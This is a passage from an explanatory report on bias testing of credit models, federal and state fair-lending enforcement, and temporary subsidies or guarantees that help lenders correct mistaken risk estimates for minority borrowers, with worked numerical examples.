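Many lenders separate the people who build models from the people who test them for bias. Only the testers can use applicants' estimated race, which makes it harder for anyone to accuse the builders of putting race into the model. But at some lenders the builders can't see the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model but not how. In the example above, a builder who couldn't see the results would not know that the two age variables caused most of the gap, and might waste weeks adjusting the debt variable.

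One lender gives its builders a tool that estimates a model's racial gap without revealing anyone's race, but it limits how often they can use it. Someone who ran it 150 times could see how small changes to the model affect the gap and work out which inputs stand in for race. The limit prevents this, but it also prevents a long search for a fairer model, which requires testing many versions. Other lenders let builders change inputs and settings freely and use data on race only to compare the finished models. Their lawyers accepted this because race is never used in training.

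Even when a team finds a fairer model, business managers decide whether to use it. According to one engineer, company policy allowed an executive to reject a fairer model as too costly and accept the legal risk of keeping the old one. Some model builders refuse to give up any accuracy at all. An outside adviser complained that they would call a change of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a gap between groups. The comparison is only partly fair, because a lender saves money by putting off retraining but may save nothing by adopting a fairer model.

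The interviews are the best available account of this work, but they probably make the industry look better than it is. Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from smaller lenders, and people who talk to researchers about fairness may describe their own programs favorably. The interviews also took place before the latest federal changes.

### Upstart and the price of accuracy

A disagreement about accuracy also decided the outcome at Upstart. In December 2020, the company and two advocacy groups announced that an outside firm, Relman Colfax, would review Upstart's lending model. After the firm found that Black applicants had a low approval ratio, it searched for alternatives and found models that would narrow the gap but predict somewhat less accurately.

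When the monitorship ended in March 2024, Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, still disagreed about whether the loss of accuracy was acceptable. Any measurement of accuracy is uncertain, because another sample of borrowers would give a slightly different figure. Relman Colfax wanted a rule under which an alternative model could qualify if its accuracy fell within this range of uncertainty for the current model. Upstart objected that a model with lower measured accuracy would probably still make worse predictions.

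Suppose a lender tests its model on 10,000 borrowers, of whom 1,000 default, and measures an AUC of 0.80. The standard error is about 0.009, so the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.82. A second model that scores 0.79 falls inside that range. But the lender would test both models on the same borrowers, so chance variation in the sample would affect both scores in largely the same way, and the lender can measure the difference between them more precisely than either model's AUC.

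Upstart's objection is statistically sound, and a lender that accepted several such losses of accuracy in a row could end up with a much worse model. But rejecting every loss, however small, would rule out most alternative models. The monitor's approach at least sets a limit that doesn't depend on whether the lender likes the result. A limit on expected losses in dollars would do the same without treating a real loss of accuracy as noise.

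### Earnest and the threat of a lawsuit

On July 10, 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Campbell alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. According to Campbell, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. She also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

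Earnest settled without admitting wrongdoing. Besides paying, it agreed to adopt written policies governing its models, test the models for unfair results, and report to the attorney general's office.

Like the complaint that started the Upstart monitorship, the complaint against Earnest concerned the use of information about applicants' colleges. The main difference was that Campbell could take Earnest to court, while Relman Colfax could not make Upstart accept its view of accuracy. The Earnest case was also easier because an analyst can test the effect of a college's default rate by removing that one input, whereas the dispute at Upstart was about a whole model.

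### Passing an audit without changing decisions

A lender can comply with a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives and still keep its model, most simply by requiring any alternative to perform at least as well on every measure. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies had such "0 change" policies and justified them by citing their interest in profit.

A lender can also put its effort into paperwork. When a model has a disparate impact, many lenders write a memo for the regulator that describes the model's inputs and performance, the tests, any alternatives, and the reasons for rejecting them. The memo can record a serious search for a better model or defend a decision the lender has already made, and an examiner who reads only the memo may not be able to tell which. One engineer said that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search.

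Some lenders avoid the question by testing less. A lawyer at one bank said the bank often skipped statistical tests for models with ordinary credit data, because such models are common practice and it was not sure what it would change. Another lender compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the differences between groups. This is close to a calibration test, which a model can pass even when another equally accurate model would approve far more people in the disadvantaged group.

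Lenders also have discretion in choosing how to measure disparity. Gillis and colleagues warn that a dishonest lender could pick a measure on which no alternative model does better, then report that it had searched for one. Even without dishonesty, the measure can determine whether a search is called for. At Upstart in 2021, only the gap in approvals was large enough to require one.

An auditor can prevent much of this by fixing the measure, the tolerance and the search method before seeing any results. Several people Black and colleagues interviewed wanted regulators to set a numerical tolerance. But detailed rules could discourage lenders from trying better methods. The lack of guidance let some lenders do very little and others experiment. One engineer reported much better results from training two neural networks against each other than from removing one input at a time.

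### Disclosure in place of limits on inputs

In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) argue against any restrictions on how lenders build their models. Their theory starts with a regulator who cares about equality and builds the model herself. They show that she should train it exactly as someone indifferent to equality would, using every input that helps predict the outcome, even if the data are biased. Her concern for equality should affect only how she uses the predictions.

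For example, she could approve most applicants with a default risk of up to 9%, and members of a disadvantaged group with a risk of up to 12%. This would expand lending to the group's best remaining applicants. If she removed useful inputs instead, she would be less able to identify those applicants. By this reasoning, the lender in the earlier example should keep both age variables and change the cutoff.

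Rambachan and colleagues then consider private lenders, who may want to discriminate. They conclude that the best regulation requires lenders to disclose their algorithms but doesn't otherwise restrict training. A regulator can inspect an algorithm to see how the lender uses its predictions, but can't inspect a loan officer's thoughts. They find that, with this disclosure, there is less discrimination when lenders use algorithms than when people make all the decisions.

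Coots and colleagues' audit supports the first part of the theory, because adding race and sex to their substitute model removed its calibration errors. But US law forbids lenders from using race to predict default or setting a higher risk limit for one race. Dropping an input may therefore be the best legal option, even though it wastes information. A loan guarantee can legally raise the limit for groups such as people with thin credit files, because the guarantee does not depend on race.

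Disclosure also works only if a regulator is willing to act on it. The theory compares disclosed algorithms with human judgment, which is the wrong comparison for a lender that already uses a model. The theory does not show that disclosure would narrow gaps more than requiring lenders to search for alternatives.

### What makes US lenders act now

Federal pressure to search for alternatives has mostly disappeared. The CFPB first announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue discrimination "based solely on statistical evidence," which, as Black and colleagues point out, essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact. It then removed the doctrine from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. In August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against many nonbank lenders, also stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like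 CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

The CFPB mainly argues that the Act contains no language about the effects of a neutral practice. The Supreme Court relied on such language in 2015, when it allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump argued more broadly that disparate-impact doctrine is unconstitutional and pushes businesses to consider race to avoid liability. The order told agencies to give these cases low priority. The FTC's decision brings it into line with the other agencies.

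Critics answer that the old rule banned only policies that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Rouzer reports that the plaintiffs also oppose two changes that narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict special purpose credit programs. They say the old ban on discouragement had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they advertised or opened branches. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit against the rule.

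In the worked example, the lender's new model does not use race and applies one rule to everyone, so defenders of the doctrine see only a choice between two models that predict about equally well. Opponents say the lender decided by race, because it chose the new model to approve more Black applicants, and 50 White applicants lost loans as a result. Their objection is weaker when the dropped variable predicts nothing, because then there was no good reason to favor those 50 people under the original model.

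The new rule doesn't settle what the Act means. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it prohibits disparate impact, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on this. Applicants can therefore still sue, and mortgage applicants can also sue under the Fair Housing Act. But lenders in the interviews worried much less about private lawsuits than about examinations. The Act also protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Until a court or a later administration restores the disparate impact doctrine, most lenders have little reason under federal law to search for an alternative model.

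States are trying to replace some of this supervision. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the California Fair Lending Examination Act around the start of October 2026 (McNamara 2026, *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust*). The law requires a state regulator to examine lenders regularly for compliance with fair-lending laws, according to *Governor Newsom Must Sign AB 801 to Strengthen Fair Lending Enforcement*, by the Greenlining Institute, which sponsored the bill. An analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee says the bill covers banks, credit unions and home-mortgage lenders, and describes it as a way to fill the gap left by the federal retreat.

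State officials are also defending lenders that try to reach more borrowers. On November 18, California joined other states in a letter to Wells Fargo opposing a federal investigation of the bank's programs to expand homeownership among households of color, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026). So a national lender that tries to reduce a racial gap may now face objections from a federal agency, even though a state may object if it doesn't try.

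Federal law generally prevents states from examining national banks, which include many of the largest lenders, although states can sue them under their own fair-lending laws. California's law requires an examination only once every four years. CalMatters notes that the state already examined licensed mortgage lenders that often under their licensing law, so for them the new law mainly changes what examiners look for. Four years is a long time for a model that changes as often as Upstart's, so to judge such a lender, examiners would also need its earlier models and the alternatives it tested and rejected.

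## How a temporary subsidy can correct a lender's estimate of risk

A lender can test a fairer model only on people whose repayments it has seen, so someone has to lend to the others first. Bouyamourn and Tolbert model a bank that will not lend to these people without a subsidy, and they calculate the size of the subsidy.

### A cheap lender, an expensive lender and a limit on losses

The model has two groups of borrowers, a majority W and a minority B. In each period a bank can make one loan to each group. Its profit on a loan follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². Banks know the average, which is positive and the same for both groups. They also know the variance for W but have to estimate it for B.

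There are two banks, a mainstream bank and a subprime bank that charges more, and borrowers take the cheapest offer they get. The mainstream bank follows a Value-at-Risk limit: the probability that its profit falls below a negative number ρ must not exceed α. It applies this limit before considering expected profit, so it may refuse a loan that it expects to make money on.

Suppose, in thousands of dollars, that ρ is −2, α is 5%, each loan earns 0.1 on average, and the variance for W is 0.8. If the bank lends only to W, it has a 0.9% chance of losing more than $2,000. If it believes that the variance for B is 2, it estimates that lending to both groups would raise that chance to 9.4%, so it refuses B. But if B's true variance is also 0.8, the real chance is 4.1%, which is within the 5% limit.

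The bank revises its estimate for B only when it sees B repay, so it cannot discover its mistake while it refuses to lend to B. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that the mainstream bank can refuse B forever, while B borrows from the subprime bank at the highest rate B's members will accept. They call this the subprime trap. The groups are equally profitable on average, so the whole difference in treatment comes from the wrong estimate and the loss limit.

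In Bouyamourn and Tolbert's setup, the subprime bank's higher interest rate increases its gains but leaves its losses unchanged. This contradicts their explanation that the bank can lend to B because the higher rate protects it from losses. In the trap, the subprime bank lends only to B, so it is just as likely to lose more than $2,000 at a high rate as at a low one. The trap still works if the subprime bank tolerates slightly larger losses. In the example, a limit of $2,230 would be enough. The 2025 version of their model did give each bank its own limit.

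### What the mortgage data add

Bouyamourn and Tolbert motivate the model with their data on 431,551 mortgage applications from 2024, all for conventional loans and from single Black or White applicants. The table includes the figures given earlier along with the rest.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 19,263 | 412,288 |
| Income missing | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Debt relative to income missing | 4.0% | 1.3% |
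| Refused, complete data | 26.1% | 9.8% |
| Refused, income missing | 57.6% | 23.1% |
| Interest above benchmark, complete data | 0.85 points | 0.62 points |
| Interest above benchmark, income missing | 1.12 points | 0.74 points |

The paper calls this analysis descriptive, and the analysis does not test the model. The data contain no repayments and do not show what variance a bank assumed when it refused someone.

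Missing income also explains little of the gap directly. If applicants with missing income had been refused only as often as other applicants of the same race, the gap between Black and White refusal rates would have fallen from about 16.9 percentage points to 16.3. Thin credit histories could matter much more than missing income, but the public mortgage data do not record them.

### Calculating the payment

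The subsidy s is the smallest payment that brings the bank within its limit when it lends to both groups:

s = max{0, ρ − (μW + μB) − Φ⁻¹(α)·√(σW² + σ̂B²)}

Here σ̂B² is the bank's current estimate of the variance for B. Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share α of outcomes below it, which is −1.645 for 5%. In the example:

s = −2 − 0.2 + 1.645 × √(0.8 + 2) = −2.2 + 2.75 = 0.55

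The bank estimates a 5% chance of losing more than $2,550. Its limit is a 5% chance of losing more than $2,000, so it needs a subsidy of $550.

Each loan to B then gives the bank one more result to learn from. Bouyamourn and Tolbert describe the bank's starting belief with an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown variance. It has two parameters, and its average is the second divided by the first minus one. With parameters 11 and 20, the average is 20 ÷ 10, or 2. This belief has the same weight as 20 past loans with a variance of 2. After M real loans with an observed variance of 0.8, the estimate is:

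σ̂B² = (20 × 2 + M × 0.8) ÷ (20 + M)

| Loans made to B | Estimated variance | Subsidy for the next loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | $552 |
| 10 | 1.60 | $348 |
| 20 | 1.40 | $240 |
| 50 | 1.14 | $93 |
| 100 | 1.00 | $7 |
| 108 | 0.99 | $0 |

The subsidy ends after about 108 loans, when the estimate falls below 0.989. It totals about $14,300, with just over half spent on the first 20 loans. The bank's expected profit on all 108 loans to B is $10,800, so in this example the subsidy costs more than the loans earn while it lasts. It can still be worthwhile because the bank keeps lending to B afterward. The subprime bank then has to drop its premium to keep any customers.

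The subsidy's cost depends heavily on how confident the bank is in its mistaken estimate. If its starting belief has the weight of 200 loans instead of 20, the subsidy lasts for about 1,070 loans and costs about $140,000, even though the borrowers are the same in both cases.

These figures assume that the observed variance stays at exactly 0.8. Real results fluctuate, so after 108 loans the bank still has a roughly even chance of needing some support. That chance falls to 5% after about 280 loans.

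### Conditions for the subsidy to end

Bouyamourn and Tolbert's main theorem is that the subsidy ends after a finite time with probability one. As the bank makes more loans, its estimate approaches the true variance. If the true variance is low enough, the estimate eventually falls to a level at which the bank no longer needs the subsidy. This reasoning is sound, but the conditions are demanding.

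B has to be safe enough, and the theorem states this condition too loosely. It requires B's variance to be below the limit for a bank that lends to one group, which is 1.63 in the example, but the proof uses the stricter limit for a bank that lends to both groups, 0.989. If the true variance is 1.2, the bank could safely lend to B alone, but lending to both groups breaks its limit however much it learns. The subsidy then falls to about $126 a loan and stays there permanently.

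The bank also has to know from the start that B's loans are as profitable on average as W's. This assumption matters because averages are harder to learn than variances. An auditor using the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power would need about 630 loans to distinguish an average profit of $100 from zero. The two groups' averages may also differ. On the fintech platform that Coots and colleagues studied, loans to Black borrowers earned the lender less than loans to other racial groups. If a bank correctly expects losses or lower profits from a group, a subsidy gives it better data but no reason to keep lending to that group once the payments stop.

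Another problem is that the model's bank makes only one loan per group in each period, while real banks make thousands, and independent gains and losses largely cancel out. Suppose the bank makes 200 loans to each group and still believes that the variance for B is 2. It expects a profit of $40,000 with a standard deviation of about $23,700. Its chance of making less than $1,000 is about 5%, so it meets a limit that allows a loss of $2,000. It therefore needs no subsidy, even though its estimate is as wrong as before.

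The trap can persist in a large bank if many borrowers in a group default together, as in a recession. But then each period, rather than each loan, counts as one observation for the bank. If a period is one quarter, 108 observations take 27 years. So the model fits best where a lender makes few loans of a given kind, such as a small bank that is starting to serve a new type of customer.

### Thin files and beliefs about race

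Bouyamourn and Tolbert attribute the inflated estimate to thin credit files. They set the observed variance of past repayments at 1 for both groups, but the bank has fewer complete files for B, so it relies more on its initial guess of the variance when it judges B. This makes B look riskier only if the initial guess is above 1, a condition they do not state.

Suppose the bank's initial guess of the variance counts as much as four loans, and the bank has 10 complete files for B and 100 for W. If the guess is 3, the bank estimates a variance of 1.57 for B and 1.08 for W. If the guess is 0.5, it estimates 0.86 for B and 0.98 for W, so B looks safer even though it has fewer complete files. A cautious bank probably starts with a pessimistic guess, in which case the trap comes from the combination of that guess and the missing data.

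The mainstream bank in the model estimates risk separately by race and refuses applicants of one race based on those estimates. In the United States this would be unlawful disparate treatment. A lawful bank could produce a similar pattern by being wary of anyone with a thin credit file, because minority applicants have thin files more often. A subsidy for loans to people with thin files would then correct the error without using anyone's race.

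### Selective lending and other forms of support

In an extension of the model, the bank can see whether an applicant from B has a complete file, and lends to those who do. Bouyamourn and Tolbert call this skimming. The bank learns the true variance for applicants with complete files but nothing about those with incomplete ones. Those applicants remain in the trap, even though an outsider would see the bank lending to the minority. A subsidy has to cover loans to applicants with incomplete files, because subsidizing minority loans in general would mostly pay for loans the bank already makes.

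Bouyamourn and Tolbert write that the bank can tolerate more uncertainty about these applicants than if it lent only to them, because profits on its other loans cushion the losses. In the running example, however, the highest variance the bank will accept falls from 1.63 for a single loan to 0.36 for a third loan alongside the other two, because each loan adds risk while the loss limit stays at $2,000. If the true variance were 0.8, loans to people with incomplete files would need a permanent subsidy of about $250 each. In practice, a bank would probably raise its loss limit as it lent more.

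Another extension replaces the two lenders with many that have different costs. The cheapest lender whose limit allows loans to B then sets the price. Competition makes this price lower than a single subprime bank would charge, but the mainstream bank still doesn't lend to B, so it doesn't learn B's actual risk.

Some banks limit the Expected Shortfall, the average result in the worst 5% of cases, and not just the chance that losses exceed a set amount. This limit requires a larger subsidy because Expected Shortfall reflects the size of the worst losses. With the same numbers, the first payment rises from $552 to about $1,250. The payment would never fall below about $410, because B's true variance of 0.8 is too high for the stricter test. A bank that switched to Expected Shortfall might also choose a looser limit, which would reduce the subsidy.

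Bouyamourn and Tolbert show that the support can be any temporary guarantee that keeps the bank within its limit while the bank learns, not just a fixed payment. They do not compare costs, but the difference is large. Suppose the funder promises to cover only the part of the bank's total loss between $2,000 and $2,552. By the bank's own estimate, this leaves it a 5% chance of losing more than $2,000, as the fixed payment does. But the funder pays only if the loss exceeds $2,000. If B's true variance is 0.8, the guarantee costs about $14 on average in the first period, compared with $552 for the fixed payment. Over all 108 loans, it costs about $470 instead of $14,300.

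The guarantee is cheap because the funder and the bank disagree about the risk. The bank thinks large losses are likely and values the protection highly, while a funder who is right about B rarely has to pay. If the funder is wrong, the guarantee costs more and lasts longer. A guarantee may also lead the bank to choose borrowers less carefully, an effect the model does not include.

### Paying a lender whose estimates are hidden

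To calculate the subsidy, a funder needs the bank's loss limit and its current estimate of B's variance. The bank has a reason to exaggerate, because reporting an estimate of 3 instead of 2 raises its first subsidy payment from about $550 to $1,010.

*Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (Kannan, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) studies how much this kind of ignorance costs. In its model, a lender on a platform such as Prosper, which connects individual lenders with borrowers, can fund one applicant at a time. The lender picks the applicant with the highest estimated return, without considering future loans. The platform wants lenders to choose fairly, meaning that no applicant ever has a better chance of a loan than someone who would earn the lender at least as much. The platform can offer the lender a bonus for choosing a particular applicant.

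If the platform sees the lender's estimates, the bonuses can be small. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the lender estimates 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30 for three borrowers, each with a margin of error of 0.05. The first two ranges overlap, so nobody can yet tell which borrower is better, and fairness requires giving both an equal chance. The third is clearly worse. The platform picks one of the first two at random. If it picks the second, it pays a bonus of 0.05, just enough to make up the difference. As the lender learns more, the ranges narrow and the bonuses shrink. Apart from minor factors, the total cost grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so 100 times as many decisions cost about 10 times as much.

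If the platform sees only whom the lender chose, the cost can be far higher. With three or more borrowers and no information about them, only a random choice is certain to be fair. To get the lender to choose randomly, the platform has to offer a bonus of at least 1, enough to override any estimate the lender might have. But the lender would accept that bonus whatever it believed, so the platform learns nothing from the choice and has to pay 1 again in the next round. The total cost therefore grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

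If the same two borrowers keep coming back, the platform can offer the lender a bonus for choosing one of them, picked at random, and lower the bonus over time. When the lender turns down a bonus, the platform learns which borrower the lender considers clearly better and can stop paying. If more than two borrowers keep coming back, the platform can accept a limited number of unfair decisions and learn from them. Neither method works for a stream of new applicants with different features, which is the usual situation in lending. The platform then has to tolerate many unfair decisions or pay in proportion to the number of applicants.

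This last result is a worst case, in which an opponent chooses the applicants to make the platform's task as hard as possible. Kannan and colleagues leave open whether the task would be easier with ordinary applicants. Still, a funder that pays a bank to learn should insist on seeing the bank's risk estimates. A subsidy would then require some of the same information as an audit, even if it requires no data on race. This weakens Bouyamourn and Tolbert's remark that subsidies avoid privacy problems.

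Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, further support the idea that such payments can be temporary. In their model, unprejudiced employers learn how to read applicants' records only by hiring people, and the groups of applicants are equally skilled. Employers learn enough about both groups without help if the groups are the same size, but if one is smaller, an early run of bad luck can lead employers to underrate it and stop hiring from it, so they never find out they were wrong.

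A standard subsidy for hiring from the smaller, less familiar group corrects employers' estimates of that group, but its total cost keeps growing with the square root of the number of hires. Komiyama and Noda propose stopping the subsidy once employers have enough data. Applicants vary enough that some in the smaller group will then look good enough to hire, so employers keep learning without payments and the total subsidy hardly grows as hiring goes on. Unlike Bouyamourn and Tolbert, Komiyama and Noda do not assume that employers already know the group's average quality, but they do assume that employers share all their hiring results and use a separate formula for each group. Lenders share much of their repayment data through the credit bureaus, but the law forbids them to use separate formulas by race.

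### Lending to rejected applicants on purpose

A lender can also learn at its own expense by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) argues that lenders often need to make partly random decisions when they see results only for the people they approve. One reason to subsidize these loans is that the lender bears the cost, while its competitors can see the new borrowers' credit records and offer them loans too.

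Lending to people whom a model would refuse can be expensive. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it approved normally. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was delinquent for at least three months in a row. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of the loans in the random sample that it would normally have approved also went bad, then so did between 73% and 84% of the rest. So Monedo was right about most of the people it refused, although some would have repaid.

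In a separate calculation, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, interest of about 17% and a loss of half the amount owed on each default. Under these assumptions, a random approval costs the lender about $59 more than a normal one, or roughly $117,000 for the whole sample. In return, Monedo learned how well its model worked on everyone who applied. Testing the model only on accepted loans gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12, a very large error.

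A lender can also fill in the missing results by guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The best method that Kozodoi and colleagues tried raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817, a useful gain that required no new loans. But the guesses come from a model trained on accepted borrowers, so they could repeat its mistakes about applicants unlike those borrowers.

Exploration costs a lender less if it tries only applicants just below its cutoff. A South African consumer lender did this in an experiment by the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*, the lender selected 787 rejected applicants whom a loan officer did not consider egregiously uncreditworthy, then encouraged its officers to approve a random portion of them. J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in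 South Africa* reports that these loans were profitable, though much less so than loans to more creditworthy applicants. Interest in that market was around 200% a year, so a loan could be profitable there at a level of risk that would cause an ordinary bank to lose money.

In *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) turn this approach into an algorithm. The lender sets a floor below its normal cutoff and approves a small random share of the applicants who score between the two. As its estimates improve, it adjusts the cutoff, the floor and the share. Yang and colleagues prove that this corrects a biased estimate when the distribution of scores in each category of borrower has a single peak. They tested the algorithm on existing datasets, including one of FICO scores, not on new loans.

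The lender can also choose which missing results to look for. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, shows that even unlimited records of approved loans may not be enough to determine how large a model's worst errors are, because those errors may involve applicants who were refused. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, revealing the most informative 16% of the hidden results removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about these errors. Revealing the same number at random removed 16%. Mansouri's method is for recovering results that already exist, such as a rejected applicant's repayments to another lender, but ranking applicants in the same way could help a lender choose the trial loans from which it would learn most.

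Yang and colleagues also suggest making a small loan before a large one. In Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model, a bank must offer a full loan or none. If the bank in the example could instead offer B a loan of about 68% of the normal size, it would stay within its loss limit despite its inflated estimate, and could start learning without a subsidy. Yang and colleagues warn that a small loan gives weaker evidence, since someone may repay it and still default on a larger one, and they find that the lender corrects its estimates more slowly. Shrinking a mortgage is also harder than shrinking a credit card limit, because a smaller loan on the same house means a larger down payment.

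## Who qualifies for a subsidy, and what data that requires

A funder has to decide whose loans qualify, whether it supports full mortgages or small trial loans. Bouyamourn and Tolbert propose subsidizing loans to one racial group, so in practice somebody would have to ask or guess who belongs to that group, which takes the same sensitive information as an audit.

The subsidy also needs that information about each person, because a funder has to decide loan by loan, while an auditor can work with probabilities. In the earlier example, 75% of the people the proxy labels Black and 5% of those it labels white are Black. If it labels one borrower in five Black, a quarter of the payments go to loans for white borrowers, and about a fifth of Black borrowers don't qualify. The funder could instead pay in proportion to each borrower's probability of being Black. That avoids labels, but it rewards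 the lender for picking applicants by surname and address.

A funder can avoid asking about race by subsidizing loans in certain places, or loans to first-time buyers or people with low incomes or little credit history. Some of the money then goes to people outside the group the subsidy is meant to help, which economists call leakage, and some members of that group get nothing.

### How much a neutral criterion leaks and misses

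Suppose a funder pays lenders $500 for each loan in a set of eligible districts. The districts have 1,000 borrowers, so the program costs $500,000. Only 300 of those borrowers belong to the group the funder wants to help, so $350,000, or 70% of the money, subsidizes loans to other people. The funder spends $3.33 for every dollar that supports a loan to the group. The group has 750 borrowers in total, and the other 450, or 60%, don't qualify because they live outside the eligible districts.

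Redrawing the map usually improves one of these figures and worsens the other. The second and third rows of the table show a wider and a narrower map for the same 750 people.

| Eligible districts | Borrowers | Group members | Payments to others | Group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 1,000 | 300 | 70% | 60% |
| Wider map | 3,000 | 600 | 80% | 20% |
| Narrower map | 200 | 120 | 40% | 84% |

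A subsidy that also reaches people outside the group can still narrow a gap in approvals. Suppose the same numbers describe applicants, and there are 7,000 applicants outside the group, 10% of whom live in the original districts. If the subsidy raises approval rates by 10 percentage points for all applicants in those districts, the overall rate rises by 4 points for the group and 1 point for other applicants, so the gap narrows by 3 points. A subsidy that raised approval rates by 10 points for everyone in the group and no one else would narrow the gap by 10 points.

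Basing eligibility on thin files gives a similar result, even though thin files are about twice as common among minority consumers. If a group makes up 20% of applicants, and 20% of its members have thin files compared with 10% of other applicants, then a third of the eligible applicants belong to the group. The other 80% of the group is ineligible.

Whether leakage is waste depends on what the subsidy is for. If lenders refuse people because their files are thin, White and Black applicants with only one credit card have the same problem, and the lender learns from a loan to either. A subsidy based on race would also leak, by paying for loans the bank would have made anyway. But if the aim is to close a racial gap with many causes, a race-neutral criterion is an expensive way to do it.

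### How programs check eligibility

Each criterion needs its own evidence, and lenders already have most of it.

| Criterion | Usual evidence | Who already holds it | Group members it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or sex | The applicant's own statement | Mortgage lenders, but few others | Those who prefer not to say |
| District | Address, matched to a map | Every lender | Those who live elsewhere |
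| Low income | Payslips or tax returns | Many lenders | Those with higher incomes and poor credit records |
| First-time buyer | Signed statement, or a credit file with no mortgage | Mortgage lenders | Those who have owned a home |
| Thin file | Credit report | Lenders and credit bureaus | Those with long but damaged records |

Self-certification means that applicants declare themselves eligible by ticking a box and signing. It is inexpensive to run, and people have more reason to answer than they do in an audit, because an answer may get them a loan. Some may lie for the same reason, and a statement about race is hard to check. People who object to the question also lose more by refusing to answer than they would in an audit.

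Lenders may not ask about race outside the mortgage market, except for special purpose credit programs. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) keeps this exception, which lets a lender ask about a characteristic that participants must share. But the rule also bars for-profit lenders from making race or sex a condition of participation, so they can no longer use the exception to ask about either.

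Deciding eligibility by district requires the least new information. The lender looks up the borrower's address, finds the census tract, and checks whether the tract is on the funder's list. It can then report only the number of loans in each tract. Checking income is more intrusive, because a tax return may reveal an employer, a divorce or a disability benefit. A mortgage lender collects such documents anyway, but a credit card issuer may ask applicants only to state their income. To guard against false claims, the funder also has to inspect some of the files, which gives a second organization access to the data.

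Some funders qualify the lender instead of each loan. The Community Development Financial Institutions (CDFI) Fund, part of the US Treasury, certifies lenders that serve poor or neglected markets and gives them grants and other support. Under the certification rules it issued in 2023, at least 60% of a lender's financing must go to approved target markets. A lender can meet this test in three ways:

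- It can match borrowers' addresses to a map of economically distressed areas.
- It can show that borrowers have low incomes, generally no more than 80% of the local median.
- It can show that borrowers belong to a group that lacks access to credit, such as Black or Hispanic people. For this it needs evidence of their race or ethnicity, usually their own statements.

The lender holds the individual records, and the CDFI Fund mainly needs the share of lending that qualifies. This arrangement is better for privacy but allows more leakage. If a lender qualifies through districts like those on the original map, where 30% of borrowers belong to the group, only 18% of its loans have to go to members of the group who live there.

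### Checking whether the gap narrowed

A district program's eligibility rules leave out race, so a funder can run the program without knowing anyone's race. To find out whether the program narrowed a racial gap, however, the funder has to compare approval rates by race before and after the program.

The evaluation may also need many applicants. Suppose the district program raises approvals from 42% to 46% for the group and from 60% to 61% for everyone else. At the usual statistical standards, an evaluator would need about 8,500 applicants from each group before the program and as many again afterward to detect this 3-point narrowing of the gap, but the group in the example has only 750. Detecting a 10-point rise in approvals within the districts would take fewer than 400 applicants before and after, and no data on race. Evaluators of a small program can therefore show that it increased lending,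 but probably not that it reduced a racial gap.

Public mortgage records already include race, so an evaluator can use them without further reducing anyone's privacy. For most other consumer loans, the evaluator would need a proxy or one of the designs that keep individual records hidden. Small-business lenders will start reporting race under the May 2026 rule. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, that rule drops the detailed categories within each race and ethnicity, so an evaluator could not tell whether a program reached both Vietnamese-owned and Chinese-owned firms, for example.

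Subsidies have a privacy advantage, but it is smaller than Bouyamourn and Tolbert suggest. If the criterion is race-neutral, nobody's race has to affect a loan or appear in a loan officer's file, and the evaluator needs only totals by race, once or twice. But an audit designed to produce only totals protects privacy just as well. A funder can do without data on race entirely only if it doesn't try to find out whether the subsidy achieved its purpose.

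### Special purpose credit programs

Until 2026, a US bank could lawfully run something close to the subsidy in Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination but exempts special purpose credit programs, which reserve or ease credit for a disadvantaged class of borrowers. Federal or state law can authorize such programs for an economically disadvantaged class. A nonprofit can run one for such a class or for its own members, and a for-profit lender can run one to meet "special social needs" if it follows the regulator's standards. The Federal Reserve wrote the first standards in 1977 and gave a program for impoverished American Indians as an example.

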